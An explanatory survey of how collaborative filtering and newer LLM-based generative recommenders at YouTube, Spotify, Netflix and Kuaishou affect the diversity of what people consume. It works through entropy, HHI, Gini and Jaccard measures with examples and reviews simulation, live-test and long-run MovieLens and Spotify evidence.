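# Long-run effects of LLM-driven recommendation on what people consume and on cultural diversity

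## What the question is and how diversity is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Streaming services, online shops and news sites depend on these systems. Recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, according to a 2015 paper. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) applies that share to the nearly 97 billion hours that subscribers watched in the first half of 2026. Companies are now building large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, into recommenders to pick, rank or describe items.

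Years of LLM-driven recommendation might narrow the range of things each person watches, hears and reads, make different people's choices more alike, and make the films, songs and books that people create less varied. Researchers and critics have argued over these possibilities since the early 2000s, but almost always about older recommenders. As of December 2026, no published field study appears to have followed the users of an LLM-driven recommender for several years, so any conclusions about the long run rest on older systems, shorter experiments and simulations.

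### How a recommender learns from its users

Some recommenders use descriptions of the items, such as author or genre, to suggest more of what a user has already liked. Collaborative filtering instead recommends what users with similar histories consumed. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" is the best-known example. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, describe the simplest version. The system counts how often each user bought each item, finds the users whose counts are most similar to a given user's, and recommends the most popular item among them. Matrix factorization, the classic refinement, compresses these counts into a short list of numbers for each user and each item, and predicts a match by multiplying the two lists.

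This procedure requires no knowledge of the items themselves, so it works equally well for novels and kitchen taps. But the system cannot recommend an item that nobody has bought yet, however much some users would enjoy it.

It also creates a feedback loop. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a cycle in which people's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and its output influences their next choices. For example, when a listener plays a song, the service logs the play. At the next retraining, that play counts as evidence that similar listeners would like the song, so the service recommends it to them. Some of them play it partly because it was recommended, and the service logs those plays too. The log therefore reflects both what listeners wanted and what the service showed them.

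Fleder and Hosanagar reduced the loop to a model small enough to solve by hand. There are two products, white and black, and a group of like-minded customers who arrive one at a time. Left alone, each would choose white with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more in the group so far, and the customer accepts the recommendation with probability *r*. Take *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5. Without recommendations white's share settles at 0.7. With them, it settles at one of two values:

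- If white gains a lasting lead, the shop always recommends it, and its share is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.85.
- If black gains a lasting lead, white sells only to customers who ignore the advice, and its share is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

White wins about 73% of the time. In the other 27%, the product that most customers like less wins through a run of early luck. Averaged over both outcomes, white's share is about 0.30 away from an even split, compared with 0.20 without the recommender, so the recommender makes sales more concentrated. The model leaves out nearly everything about real catalogues, including the possibility that customers get bored, but it shows that a feedback loop can magnify a small lead even when nobody's tastes change.

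### Four levels of diversity

Much of the literature uses "diversity" to mean several things. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and found the terminology fragmented, so they recorded whether each study measures its outcome at the level of a single user, a single item, the model or the whole system. For cultural consumption, it helps to distinguish four quantities.

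Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Similarity between users is how much different people's consumption overlaps, and a rise in it is called homogenisation. Aggregate diversity is how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread across the catalogue. Variety of production is how many different kinds of work artists and studios make.

Similarity between users and aggregate diversity can move independently. Fleder and Hosanagar point out that two populations of perfectly similar users can have entirely different aggregate sales, since everyone in one may buy the same single product while everyone in the other buys every product in equal amounts. They also distinguish sales diversity from product variety, the range a firm offers, which they hold fixed. Most later simulations do something similar. In the model that Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) built for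 *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, for example, five new items arrive every round whatever users consume. This simplification is reasonable over weeks, but over a decade it leaves out one of the main ways recommendation could affect culture, since producers can see what the system promotes and could change what they make in response.

### The measures and a worked example

Four formulas do most of the work in this field. Shannon entropy measures how spread out a set of choices is:

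H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of consumption that goes to item i. If someone consumes n items equally, the entropy is log₂ n, which is 0 bits for one item, 1 bit for two and 2 bits for four. Some researchers use the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit. The formula applies to one person's choices or to everyone's choices pooled.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use for market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

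HHI = Σ sᵢ²

With N items, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) ranges from 1/N, when all are equally popular, to 1, when one item accounts for all consumption. Its reciprocal is the number of equally popular items that would produce the same HHI, so an HHI of 0.25 corresponds to four such items.

The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality, starts from a curve. Rank the items from least to most consumed and plot the cumulative share of consumption against the cumulative share of items. Perfect equality gives a diagonal line, and inequality makes the curve sag below it. The Gini is the area between diagonal and curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. In algebra, for n items with consumption counts xᵢ and mean count x̄:

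G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

A value of 0 means equal consumption and a value near 1 means that a few items account for almost all of it.

Jaccard similarity compares two people. If Iᵤ and Iᵥ are the sets of items that users u and v have consumed, then:

J(u,v) = |Iᵤ ∩ Iᵥ| / |Iᵤ ∪ Iᵥ|

The Jaccard index of two users is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that either has consumed. Researchers usually average it over many pairs of users. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, computed it both for pairs with similar tastes and for random pairs. The choice of pairs matters because a good recommender should somewhat increase the overlap between users with similar tastes, while growing overlap between random users is harder to explain as better service.

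*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that illustrates these measures. Four users of a platform with four titles each consume a different one (A, B, C or D). After the platform adds a recommender, all four consume A and B in equal amounts. The top two rows of the table give the values before and after this change, and the other rows show two other possibilities.

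| What the four users consume | Individual entropy | Average Jaccard | Aggregate entropy | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D respectively | 0 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 |
| Everyone A and B | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone A, B, C and D | 2 bits | 1 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 |
| Everyone A only | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0.75 |

Each user's range has doubled, raising individual entropy from 0 bits to 1, so all four could truthfully say that the service has broadened what they consume. But pooled entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 1, the HHI has doubled, and users who had nothing in common now have identical histories.

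The reverse change has the opposite effect. If everyone starts with A and B, and a more personal recommender then steers each user to the one title that suits them best, each individual's diversity falls from 1 bit to 0 while the platform's rises from 1 bit to 2. Holtz and colleagues found a version of this in podcast listening on Spotify, where personalised recommendations narrowed the range of categories that individual listeners heard and made listeners less like one another.

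When all users consume the same amount, aggregate entropy equals average individual entropy plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much users differ from one another. Before the recommender, individual entropy is 0 bits and the divergence is 2, so aggregate entropy is 2 bits; afterwards, they are 1 and 0, so it is 1 bit. If individual entropy rises while aggregate entropy falls, people's consumption must have become more alike. Pooled figures can therefore mislead when used alone. Four people who each consume a different title produce the same aggregate entropy, HHI and Gini as four people who each consume all four titles equally, although the first group has no titles in common and the second group's consumption is identical.

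The two concentration measures, the HHI and the Gini, can also disagree. The HHI squares each title's share, so large shares get most of the weight. One title with 10% of all viewing adds 0.01 to the HHI, while a hundred titles that split the same 10% equally add only 0.0001 between them. The Gini depends on the whole ranking, including the thousands of titles that almost nobody watches. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki et al., 2025) uses a model of Netflix viewing to estimate what would happen if simpler methods replaced the current recommender. In the model, matrix factorization raised the HHI by 37.5% and a popularity ranking raised it by 42.5%. The Gini rose by 1.1% with matrix factorization and fell by 0.1% with the popularity ranking, so a reader who saw only the Gini would conclude that the choice of recommender barely affects concentration.

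Which items are included in the calculation matters just as much. Barlacchi and colleagues compute each person's Gini only over the items that person has consumed. In the four-user example that figure is 0 both before and after, because each user consumes either one title or two titles equally. This version measures how evenly people divide their attention among the items they consume, and it can stay the same when a person takes up new ones. Removing titles from the catalogue causes a similar problem. If C and D fail commercially and the platform drops them, a Gini computed over the remaining titles returns to 0, which indicates perfect equality even though the catalogue has halved.

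Measured diversity also depends on what counts as a different item. Aridor and colleagues count titles, while Holtz and colleagues use thirteen podcast categories. Someone who watches twenty crime series consumes many titles but only one genre.

### Three expectations

The optimistic view came first. In *The Long Tail*, published in October 2004, Chris Anderson, editor in chief of Wired, argued that physical shops stock hits because they can carry only what sells to a local crowd, and that online shops have no such limit. A typical record shop carried about 40,000 tracks, while the music service Rhapsody offered more than 735,000, and each of its top 400,000 had at least one listener every month. Anderson expected recommendations to lead people into this "long tail" of obscure work. He showed that three clicks on Rhapsody led from Britney Spears to Pink, No Doubt and then the Selecter, a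 ska band from Coventry. He expected the cultural benefit to be "much more diversity".

His figures show that people will consume obscure work when they can get it, but they do not separate the effect of recommendation from that of a larger selection. His opening story is also less one-sided than he made it, because recommendation rescued an obscure book by turning it into a hit. *Touching the Void*, a forgotten mountaineering book from 1988, revived when Amazon began suggesting it to readers of the newer best-seller *Into Thin Air*. Sales led to more recommendations and more sales, and the old book eventually spent 14 weeks on the New York Times best-seller list and outsold the new one by more than two to one.

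Eli Pariser, a former executive director of the campaign group MoveOn.org, took the pessimistic side in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, he argued that personalised filters create "a unique universe of information for each of us". He stressed that each person is alone in the bubble, and called it a centrifugal force that pulls people apart. He was making two claims, one about the range of what each person sees and one about how similar users are to each other. He wrote mainly about news and search, but extended the argument to film in a 2011 interview with The Marginalian, also titled *The Filter Bubble*. He said Netflix's system would recommend a film that a viewer will rate four stars before one with an even chance of five stars or one. This is correct if the system ranks films by expected rating, because the second film's expected rating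 is only three stars.

Pariser began with an anecdote about a Google search that gave him and a friend almost entirely different results, but he never supplied a way to measure the filter bubble. Anwar and colleagues later proposed one. They place every item on a numerical scale of genre, then divide the variation between users' average positions by the average variation within each user's own consumption. The ratio rises when users drift apart and also when each user's range shrinks, both of which worried Pariser. Readers cannot tell which change caused a rise unless the two variations are also reported separately.

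Fleder and Hosanagar offered a third expectation in 2009, that recommenders could widen each person's range and still concentrate the market. They simulated 50 consumers and 50 products on a two-dimensional map of tastes, where people prefer nearby products but at first know mainly the mainstream ones near the centre. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each recommender. A standard collaborative filter raised the Gini from 0.72 to 0.81 and reduced the average number of different items each person bought from 1.67 to 1.47. A variant that marks down popular items raised that average from 1.67 to 1.83, but the Gini still rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.74, because the products consumers discovered were ones that others had already bought. Researchers now call this combination the diversity paradox, and later simulations have questioned whether the individual gain lasts.

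The effect in the variant is small, and aggregate diversity rose in 17% of its runs. Whether a recommender reduces diversity also depends on what it is compared with. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave consumers a best-seller list instead of a recommender, the Gini coefficient reached 0.85, meaning demand was more concentrated than under either collaborative filter. Personal recommendations may therefore spread demand when they replace a best-seller list, but concentrate it when they are added to a shop that had no such list.

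All three expectations can hold at once, because they concern different measures and different comparisons. Suppose a local shop has room for two titles, one crime novel and one romance, and a new online shop stocks four of each. Before the online shop has a recommender, four readers each buy one crime novel and one romance there, all of them different. Pooled entropy is 3 bits, against at most 1 bit in the local shop. The online shop then adds a recommender. Two of the readers slightly prefer crime, so it recommends the same three crime novels to both, and they buy them. The other two readers are recommended the same three romances and buy those. Each person now reads three titles instead of two, but pooled entropy has dropped to about 2.6 bits and two books have lost their only buyer, as Fleder and Hosanagar would predict. Every reader has gone from two genres to one, and the crime readers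 no longer share any genre with the romance readers, as Pariser's bubble would predict. Sales are still spread far more widely than they could be in the local shop, as Anderson said they would be.

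## How language models now choose videos, songs and films

Collaborative filtering depends on records of who consumed what. Language models can add information about what an item contains, along with general knowledge from their training text. How much this changes recommendations depends on the model's job, and "LLM-driven recommendation" can mean three quite different things.

LLM-driven recommendation can mean a recommender that works like a language model. Just as an LLM predicts the next word in a sequence, this kind of recommender predicts the next video or song someone will play from those they have already played. Some companies train an existing LLM further on their own logs, while others borrow only the architecture and train a new model from scratch. The resulting generative recommender produces the code for an item, much as an LLM produces a word, instead of scoring a fixed list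 of items.

LLM-driven recommendation can also mean that a company keeps its existing non-LLM recommender for most of the selection and adds an LLM for supporting tasks, such as describing each user's interests, reordering a list or writing extra training data.

LLM-driven recommendation can also mean asking a general chatbot to suggest a film or a book. The chatbot answers mainly from its training text. It normally has no record of what people with similar tastes went on to watch or read, so its suggestions depend on what people have written about.

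### From a video to a code

An LLM picks each word from a fixed vocabulary. A video platform cannot add every video to that vocabulary, because it may have billions of them and receives more every minute. Semantic IDs avoid this problem by representing each item as a short sequence of codes from a small set.

D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*, explain how this works for podcast episodes. A text encoder first turns an episode's title and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for episodes with similar content. Residual quantization then turns the embedding into codes. It uses several codebooks, each a numbered set of reference points. At the first level it finds the point nearest to the embedding, records that point's number and subtracts the point from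 the embedding. It then does the same to the remainder with the next codebook. If r₀ is the embedding and μ(m, j) is point j in codebook m, then at each level m:

cₘ = the j that minimises ‖rₘ₋₁ − μ(m, j)‖

rₘ = rₘ₋₁ − μ(m, cₘ)

The first code gives a broad category, such as news, and later codes add detail, such as sports news. Spotify uses four levels of 256 codes each, so 1,024 codes can form about 4.3 billion different IDs.

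Here is a small version with two levels and embeddings of only two numbers.

| Video | Embedding | Nearest point, level 1 | Remainder | Nearest point, level 2 | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread tutorial | (9, 3) | 1, at (8, 2) | (1, 1) | 1, at (1, 1) | 1-1 |
| Ramen tutorial | (7, 2) | 1, at (8, 2) | (−1, 0) | 2, at (−1, 0) | 1-2 |
| Football highlights | (1, 8) | 2, at (1, 9) | (0, −1) | 3, at (0, −1) | 2-3 |

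The two cooking videos share the first code, or prefix, and differ in the second. The model trains on many users' histories written in these codes. At each step it predicts the next code, and training raises the probability it assigns to the code that actually came next.

Suppose the model gives a first code of 1 a probability of 80% for one viewer, and a first code of 2 a probability of 20%. After a 1, it gives the bread video 70% and the ramen video 30%. After a 2, the football video is the only option. The overall probability is 80% × 70% = 56% for the bread video, 80% × 30% = 24% for the ramen video and 20% for the football video.

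The model still has to turn these probabilities into a list, usually with beam search, which keeps the most probable sequences of codes. If the list has two places, beam search fills them with bread and ramen and leaves out football, although the model puts the chance that this viewer will watch football next at one in five. Picking at random according to the probabilities would put football first a fifth of the time. So the way a system turns its predictions into a list can narrow what people see, even when the predictions are accurate.

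### YouTube's PLUM

*PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes a generative recommender that YouTube uses for both long videos and Shorts. It starts as a version of Gemini, Google's LLM. Each video has a semantic ID, a code that combines several kinds of content data, and training also encourages similar IDs for videos that people often watch together. The engineers then train Gemini on equal parts watch histories and video descriptions, so that it links the IDs to both behaviour and words. Finally, they train it to predict the ID of the next video that a user clicks.

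PLUM is live, but it only proposes candidates. Other models rank its suggestions alongside those from older systems before anything reaches the viewer.

He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95% of each recommender's impressions (the times a video appeared on someone's screen). PLUM's figure was 2.6 times that of the older model for long videos and 13.24 times for Shorts. This is the strongest evidence in the companies' papers that an LLM-based recommender can spread exposure over more of the catalogue. However, the count covers only the videos PLUM supplied, and it measures aggregate rather than individual diversity.

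People spent 28% less time per view on long videos recommended by PLUM than on those recommended by the older model, but they watched a larger fraction of each one, which suggests that PLUM favoured shorter videos. He and colleagues also report that beam search performed better than random decoding, but with some loss of diversity.

### Spotify's GLIDE and NEO

GLIDE, the podcast recommendation system that D'Amico and colleagues describe, adapts a small LLM whose weights anyone can download. Its prompt includes the codes of recent episodes, the listener's country and favourite topics, a summary of long-term taste from an existing collaborative-filtering model, and an instruction to recommend something either familiar or unfamiliar. The instruction matters because listening logs contain more returns to familiar shows than first listens to new ones, so a model trained on both together is biased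 towards familiar shows.

In live tests with millions of users, GLIDE increased "non-habitual" listening from Spotify's home page by up to 5.4% and the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. A show counts as non-habitual if the listener has spent less than ten minutes on it in the past 28 days, so the 5.4% includes people going back to shows they had dropped. The results show that an LLM-based recommender can get people to try things, but not whether different listeners discovered different shows or mostly the same few, or whether they were still listening to a wider range months later.

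*A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO, a more ambitious Spotify model that was tested only on past data. NEO handles artists, podcasts and audiobooks in a single catalogue of more than 10 million items, and can mix recommendations with written explanations. In the tests, the podcast episode that a person actually played next appeared among NEO's top ten suggestions 58% more often than among those of Spotify's production system. The tests measured accuracy, speed and the quality of the explanations, but not diversity.

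### Netflix's GenPage

Netflix has published work on two generative models, neither of which started from an existing LLM. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on sequences of member behaviour. In a one-week "shadow" evaluation covering a million users, they compared the model's rankings with what those users then did. They measured ranking accuracy but did not measure diversity.

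*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that generates a whole Netflix homepage, row by row and title by title. The model represents each film or series by its own single code, combined with information about its cast, plot and genre, instead of a multi-part semantic ID. In a 14-day live test, it chose from titles and rows that Netflix's existing system had already shortlisted. Wang and colleagues do not say whether Netflix has since given it to all members.

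The GenPage paper reports that GenPage changed the mix of titles on people's screens, including the balance between new and established titles and between series and films. Nobody had intended this, and the paper does not give the direction or size of the changes. Members found something to watch after seeing fewer titles, so the researchers suspect that the model was personalising more precisely.

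One part of GenPage's training puts obscure titles at a disadvantage. For each title that a member saw, it adds randomly chosen titles as examples of bad choices. For example, if every title serves as a bad example 100 times, a hit with 10,000 good examples has 100 times as many good as bad, while a niche film with 10 good examples has 10 times as many bad as good. Wang and colleagues call this effect a "popularity prior" and keep it because a few chance plays could otherwise make a niche title look far better than it is. The precaution is sensible, but it also makes it harder for a good obscure film to get noticed.

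The paper reports one encouraging result on diversity, from offline tests of a version that had not gone live. This version was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for the quality of the whole page. It chose titles for each page that were less similar to one another, even though the reward did not include diversity. The result concerns variety within a single page, not differences between members.

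### Kuaishou's OneRec

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has gone furthest in replacing its old recommender. *OneRec* (2025) describes a model that generates a list of videos directly, combining steps that most platforms give to separate models. In its first test, on 1% of the main page's traffic, watch time rose by 1.68%. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *OneRec Technical Report* that the model later handled about a quarter of all requests on feeds with 400 million daily users.

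The most worrying diversity result in these papers comes from OneRec-V2, OneRec's successor. In the main test, the new model answered only some of the test group's requests. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore also describes a smaller group, set up so that the model answered every request. In that group, likes rose by 15.0% on the main Kuaishou app and 12.8% on Kuaishou Lite, but views of "cold-start" videos, new ones with little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. "Cluster density" also rose, by 11.7% and 7.9%, which probably means that people's recommendations bunched more tightly around the same kinds of video. The report calls these trends concerning and leaves them for future work.

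OneRec-V2 would have seemed a clear success if Kuaishou had measured only engagement. If newcomers lost more than a third of their views for years, fewer of them might keep making videos, and the catalogue could become less varied. This is an inference, because Kuaishou measured views but not what creators did afterwards.

The later *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) covers a reasoning model that works alongside OneRec. In a ten-day live test in Kuaishou's local-services section, the model's main gains were in revenue and impressions.

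Engagement was the main test of success for most of these systems, and the changes were usually well under 1%:

| System | Compared with | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| PLUM | YouTube's older model, given the same number of extra candidates | Engaged users +0.07% (long videos), +0.28% (Shorts) |
| GenPage | Netflix's existing homepage system | Main engagement measure +0.24% |
| OneRec | Kuaishou's existing system | Time in app +0.54% (main app), +1.24% (Lite) |
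| OneRec-V2, main test | OneRec | Time in app +0.47% (main app), +0.74% (Lite) |

Small averages like these can accompany large changes in what people see, as the fall in new-video views at Kuaishou shows.

### LLMs that look for new interests

Google has tried using LLMs to break the feedback loop. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, grouped the videos on a large short-video platform into 761 clusters by topic. They gave Gemini two clusters from a user's recent history and asked it to name a new one that the user might enjoy. One example pairs a cluster about buses and trucks with one about tropical fruit, and the suggested new cluster is about sharks and other sea life. An ordinary recommender then picked videos from the new cluster.

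Running an LLM every time someone opens the app would cost too much, so the researchers asked it in advance about all 761 × 761 = 579,121 pairs of clusters and stored the answers in a table. In live tests, clusters new to the user made up a larger share of this system's recommendations than of any other recommender's on the platform. More people also watched videos from many different clusters within a week.

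This is good evidence of a short-run gain in individual diversity, but the table could make people's viewing more alike. Two viewers whose histories yield the same pair of clusters get the same new topic, even if the rest of their tastes differ. The choice of topic is therefore much less personal than the final choice of videos.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, tried to make the suggestions more appealing without making them less novel. Training the LLM on more viewing histories did not help and risked strengthening the feedback loop, because the model repeated its training examples about 40% of the time. Rewarding it for suggestions that users liked did not work either, because it learned to keep proposing a few popular subjects such as cats, toys and the band BTS.

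The company solved this by using one model to generate many possible new interests and another to select those that users are likely to enjoy. This version had a slightly smaller share of new topics than the original LLM system, but the share was still the highest on the platform, and users engaged with more topics. The company put this version into production.

In the most recent of these experiments, reported in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a small version of Gemini describe in ordinary language each viewer's existing interests and related new ones. During a live test of over 30 days, the number of topics that people engaged with rose by a statistically significant but tiny 0.04%. If a typical viewer engages with 25 topics, that amounts to one extra topic for every hundred viewers.

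The test also suggests why the effect was so small. Videos from the new interests got 40.91% fewer impressions than videos from existing ones, because the later ranking model chose them less often. When they did appear, people were 13.6% more likely to watch them. The paper concludes that the ranking model was failing to show people new material they would like. That may be right, but the 13.6% does not prove it. If the ranking model chose only the most promising of the unfamiliar videos, those would do well even if the rejected ones would have done poorly. A better test would show people some of the rejected videos at random.

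### Why exposure might widen or narrow

Semantic IDs ought to help new and rare items. A noodle tutorial uploaded today will probably get an ID that begins like those of other cooking videos, so the model can recommend it to keen cooks before anyone has watched it. De Nadai and colleagues tested how much NEO relies on similar items having similar IDs by shuffling the IDs. The right item then appeared in the top ten 59.7% less often.

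However, OneRec also generates semantic IDs, and new videos still lost views when OneRec-V2 took over. A meaningful ID makes it possible to recommend a new video, but the model may still be more likely to recommend an older one that thousands of viewers have liked.

Written instructions could also widen what people find. Changing one word of GLIDE's prompt can shift its recommendations from familiar to unfamiliar shows. When De Nadai and colleagues changed the type of item named in NEO's instructions, all 30 of its suggestions switched to the new type. Spotify's prompted playlists give listeners some of this control by letting them type a request for the playlist they want. Someone tired of their usual music can say so, whereas an ordinary recommender would have to infer it from skipped songs.

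The effect depends on who steers the recommendations and what they ask for. Spotify, not the listener, sets GLIDE's instruction. People who can type any request may ask for more of what they already like, and none of these papers measures how such requests affect the variety of what people consume. Written profiles could let users see and correct what a system has inferred about them. Users' complaints in the 2026 Google study included outdated interests and interests inferred from occasional viewing, but Wang and colleagues leave user editing for later work.

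The codes that help new items can also keep some items from being recommended. If two items have the same ID, the model cannot tell them apart, and NEO returns the more popular one. De Nadai and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they chose at random instead, so the choice seems to make little difference to the average user, though it can matter a great deal to the maker of an item that never appears. In PLUM, 96.7% of videos have a unique ID, but in a catalogue of billions the remaining 3.3% is at least tens of millions of videos.

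Shared pretraining is another possible source of sameness, because platforms that start from similar LLMs may inherit similar associations between tastes. PLUM suggests that this effect is modest once a model has trained enough on a platform's own data. It compared a model that started from Gemini with one that started from random values. After both had the full YouTube training, the Gemini-based model's top ten suggestions included the next video a user watched 28% of the time, compared with 27% for the other model. Pretraining probably matters more in Google's interest-exploration systems, where the LLM itself determines which topic should follow which.

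Closely fitting recommendations to past behaviour is the oldest pressure towards narrower consumption, and it may still be the strongest. Generative recommenders can use long histories and respond within a session, and companies reward them for predicting what people will click or watch. They also increasingly learn from their own output. When Kuaishou's engineers added reactions to OneRec's own recommendations to its training data, the change in likes on the main app went from −0.2% to +2.9%, so the company has a good commercial reason to keep doing this. Netflix's researchers warn that repeatedly training GenPage on pages from its earlier versions risks making the model degenerate, and they add further training based on members' reactions to counter this. Their 14-day live test was long enough to measure a change in engagement but covered very few rounds of this retraining.

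## What years of MovieLens and Spotify records show

Live tests of the new generative recommenders lasted weeks, but researchers have used records from older services to follow what individuals watched and heard over months or years. These records all predate LLM-driven recommendation. People also chose whether to use the service or follow its recommendations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the recommendations from the habits of the people who followed them.

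### Film tastes narrowed on MovieLens

MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website from the University of Minnesota where people rate films and get recommendations for other films. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) used its records to examine whether people's choices narrowed as they kept using a collaborative filter.

In a post on the research group's website, Nguyen (2014) explains that the researchers dropped each person's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens suggests those films to learn a newcomer's tastes. They also dropped the next three months, when people may still be rating films they saw before joining. They then split each person's remaining history into blocks of ten consecutive ratings and compared the beginning with the end.

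The researchers counted how many of each person's blocks included a film that MovieLens had recommended. They put people who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks in the "following" group and people who never took any in the "ignoring" group, and left everyone else out of both groups.

The researchers compared films using the tag genome, a dataset that describes each film's content through user-written tags. Two films are close if similar tags fit both. The usual method compares films by who rated them, which can show whether two films have the same fans but not whether their content is similar.

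The recommendations became slightly narrower over time, and so did the range of films that people rated. But that range narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them, and users who followed them gave their films higher ratings. A 2021 thesis, *Are We Watching More Diverse Movies in the Digital Age?*, also found that MovieLens users' choices became less diverse over time.

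Nguyen concluded that people's consumption naturally narrows as they develop preferences and that recommenders can slow this narrowing. The post's headline overstates the finding with the claim that taking recommendations "improves consumption diversity". Diversity fell even among users who followed recommendations, though by less than among those who ignored them. The result is also based on ratings, which leave out films that people watched but did not rate. The users who ignored the recommendations could still have taken suggestions from Netflix, critics or friends.

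### How people can narrow without a recommender

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) proposes a model to explain the MovieLens result. In the model, viewers do not know how much they will enjoy a film until they have seen it, but each film they see teaches them something about similar ones. Someone who enjoys *John Wick* has good reason to expect to enjoy its sequel, but learns much less about whether they would enjoy an unrelated film.

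The paper works through an example with four films arranged in a circle, so that each has two similar neighbours and one dissimilar film opposite. The viewer starts with the same expectation for all of them, a value of 0 with a variance of 1. The correlation between the values of neighbouring films is 0.5, and between opposite films it is 0.5² = 0.25. Suppose the viewer watches the first film and gets a value of 0.5 from it:

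- The expected value of each neighbour rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its variance falls to 0.75.
- The expected value of the opposite film rises to only 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and its variance falls to about 0.94.

The viewer therefore chooses a neighbour next. If the first film had disappointed, with a value of −0.5, the neighbours' values would have dropped to −0.25 and the opposite film's to −0.125, so the viewer would have tried something different.

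Risk aversion can lead viewers to choose similar films even after one disappoints them. The model subtracts half the variance, multiplied by a risk-aversion number γ, from each film's expected value. After the disappointment, a neighbouring film is worth −0.25 − 0.375γ and the opposite film about −0.125 − 0.469γ. If γ is greater than about 1.33, the viewer prefers the neighbouring film because its quality is easier to predict.

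In this model, the recommender gives viewers accurate information about the part of each film's value that is the same for everyone. People then venture further from what they know, as the MovieLens users who followed recommendations seemed to do. But because everyone gets the same information about quality, their choices also become more alike. The MovieLens study compared the range of films within each person's history, so it could not have detected this growing similarity between people. The simulation shows only that people could narrow in this way without an algorithm. Testing whether MovieLens users actually did would require data on what they expected of films they had not seen.

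### Recommended songs were more alike

Spotify's records seem to show the opposite. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) starts with the listening histories of more than 100 million people, who played songs about 70 billion times in 28 days of July 2019. To track changes over time, it adds the same 28 days of each month back to July 2018. Most of the analysis covers paying subscribers, because free users have less control over which songs they play.

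The researchers measured diversity with song embeddings. Spotify trained a model on more than 850 million playlists to predict a missing song from the songs around it. Songs that often appear on the same playlists end up with similar embeddings, each a list of 40 numbers. A listener's generalist-specialist score is the average similarity between the songs they played and the centre of their listening. If sⱼ is the embedding of song j and wⱼ is the number of times the listener played it, then:

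μ = Σ wⱼ sⱼ / Σ wⱼ

GS = Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σ wⱼ

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. A high score means narrow listening. For example, suppose song embeddings have only two numbers and two listeners each play two songs equally often. The first listener's songs are fairly similar, at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and give a score of about 0.95. The second listener's songs are dissimilar, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and give a score of about 0.71. Entropy ignores how similar the songs are, so it would be 1 bit for both listeners.

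Anderson and colleagues gave each subscriber one diversity score for "organic" listening, such as searches and the person's own playlists, and another for "programmed" listening, such as personalised playlists and radio stations that Spotify generates from a song. For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was less diverse.

People's overall listening diversity was fairly stable. Their scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores the next month and 0.56 with their scores a year later. People whose listening became more diverse had shifted away from programmed listening and towards their own playlists.

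Subscribers who listened widely were also more likely to stay. Among the least active subscribers, the proportion who had left a year later was 30 percentage points above the overall average for the narrowest listeners and 5 points above it for the widest. Among highly active subscribers, it was 3 points above average for narrow listeners and 7 below for wide ones. If variety keeps people subscribed, Spotify has a commercial reason to protect it. But Anderson and colleagues point out that people may listen widely and stay subscribed because they love music, in which case pushing variety on other subscribers would not keep them.

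The gap between organic and programmed listening may reflect what listeners want at the time, which makes it hard to interpret. Someone might start a radio station for quiet piano music while working, and later search for songs from five genres for a party. The station is narrower because the listener wanted something narrow. Without it, the same person might have played one piano album on repeat, which would have been even less varied.

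Two features of the score could also exaggerate the gap. Small samples tend to look narrow, and a person who plays a single song scores exactly 1, so programmed listening will probably look narrow for anyone with only a few programmed plays. Anderson and colleagues do not describe a correction for this when they compare the two kinds of listening. And if a recommender picks songs partly because their embeddings are close to a listener's average, as one of the paper's ranking methods does, its choices will look narrow on a score built from the same embeddings.

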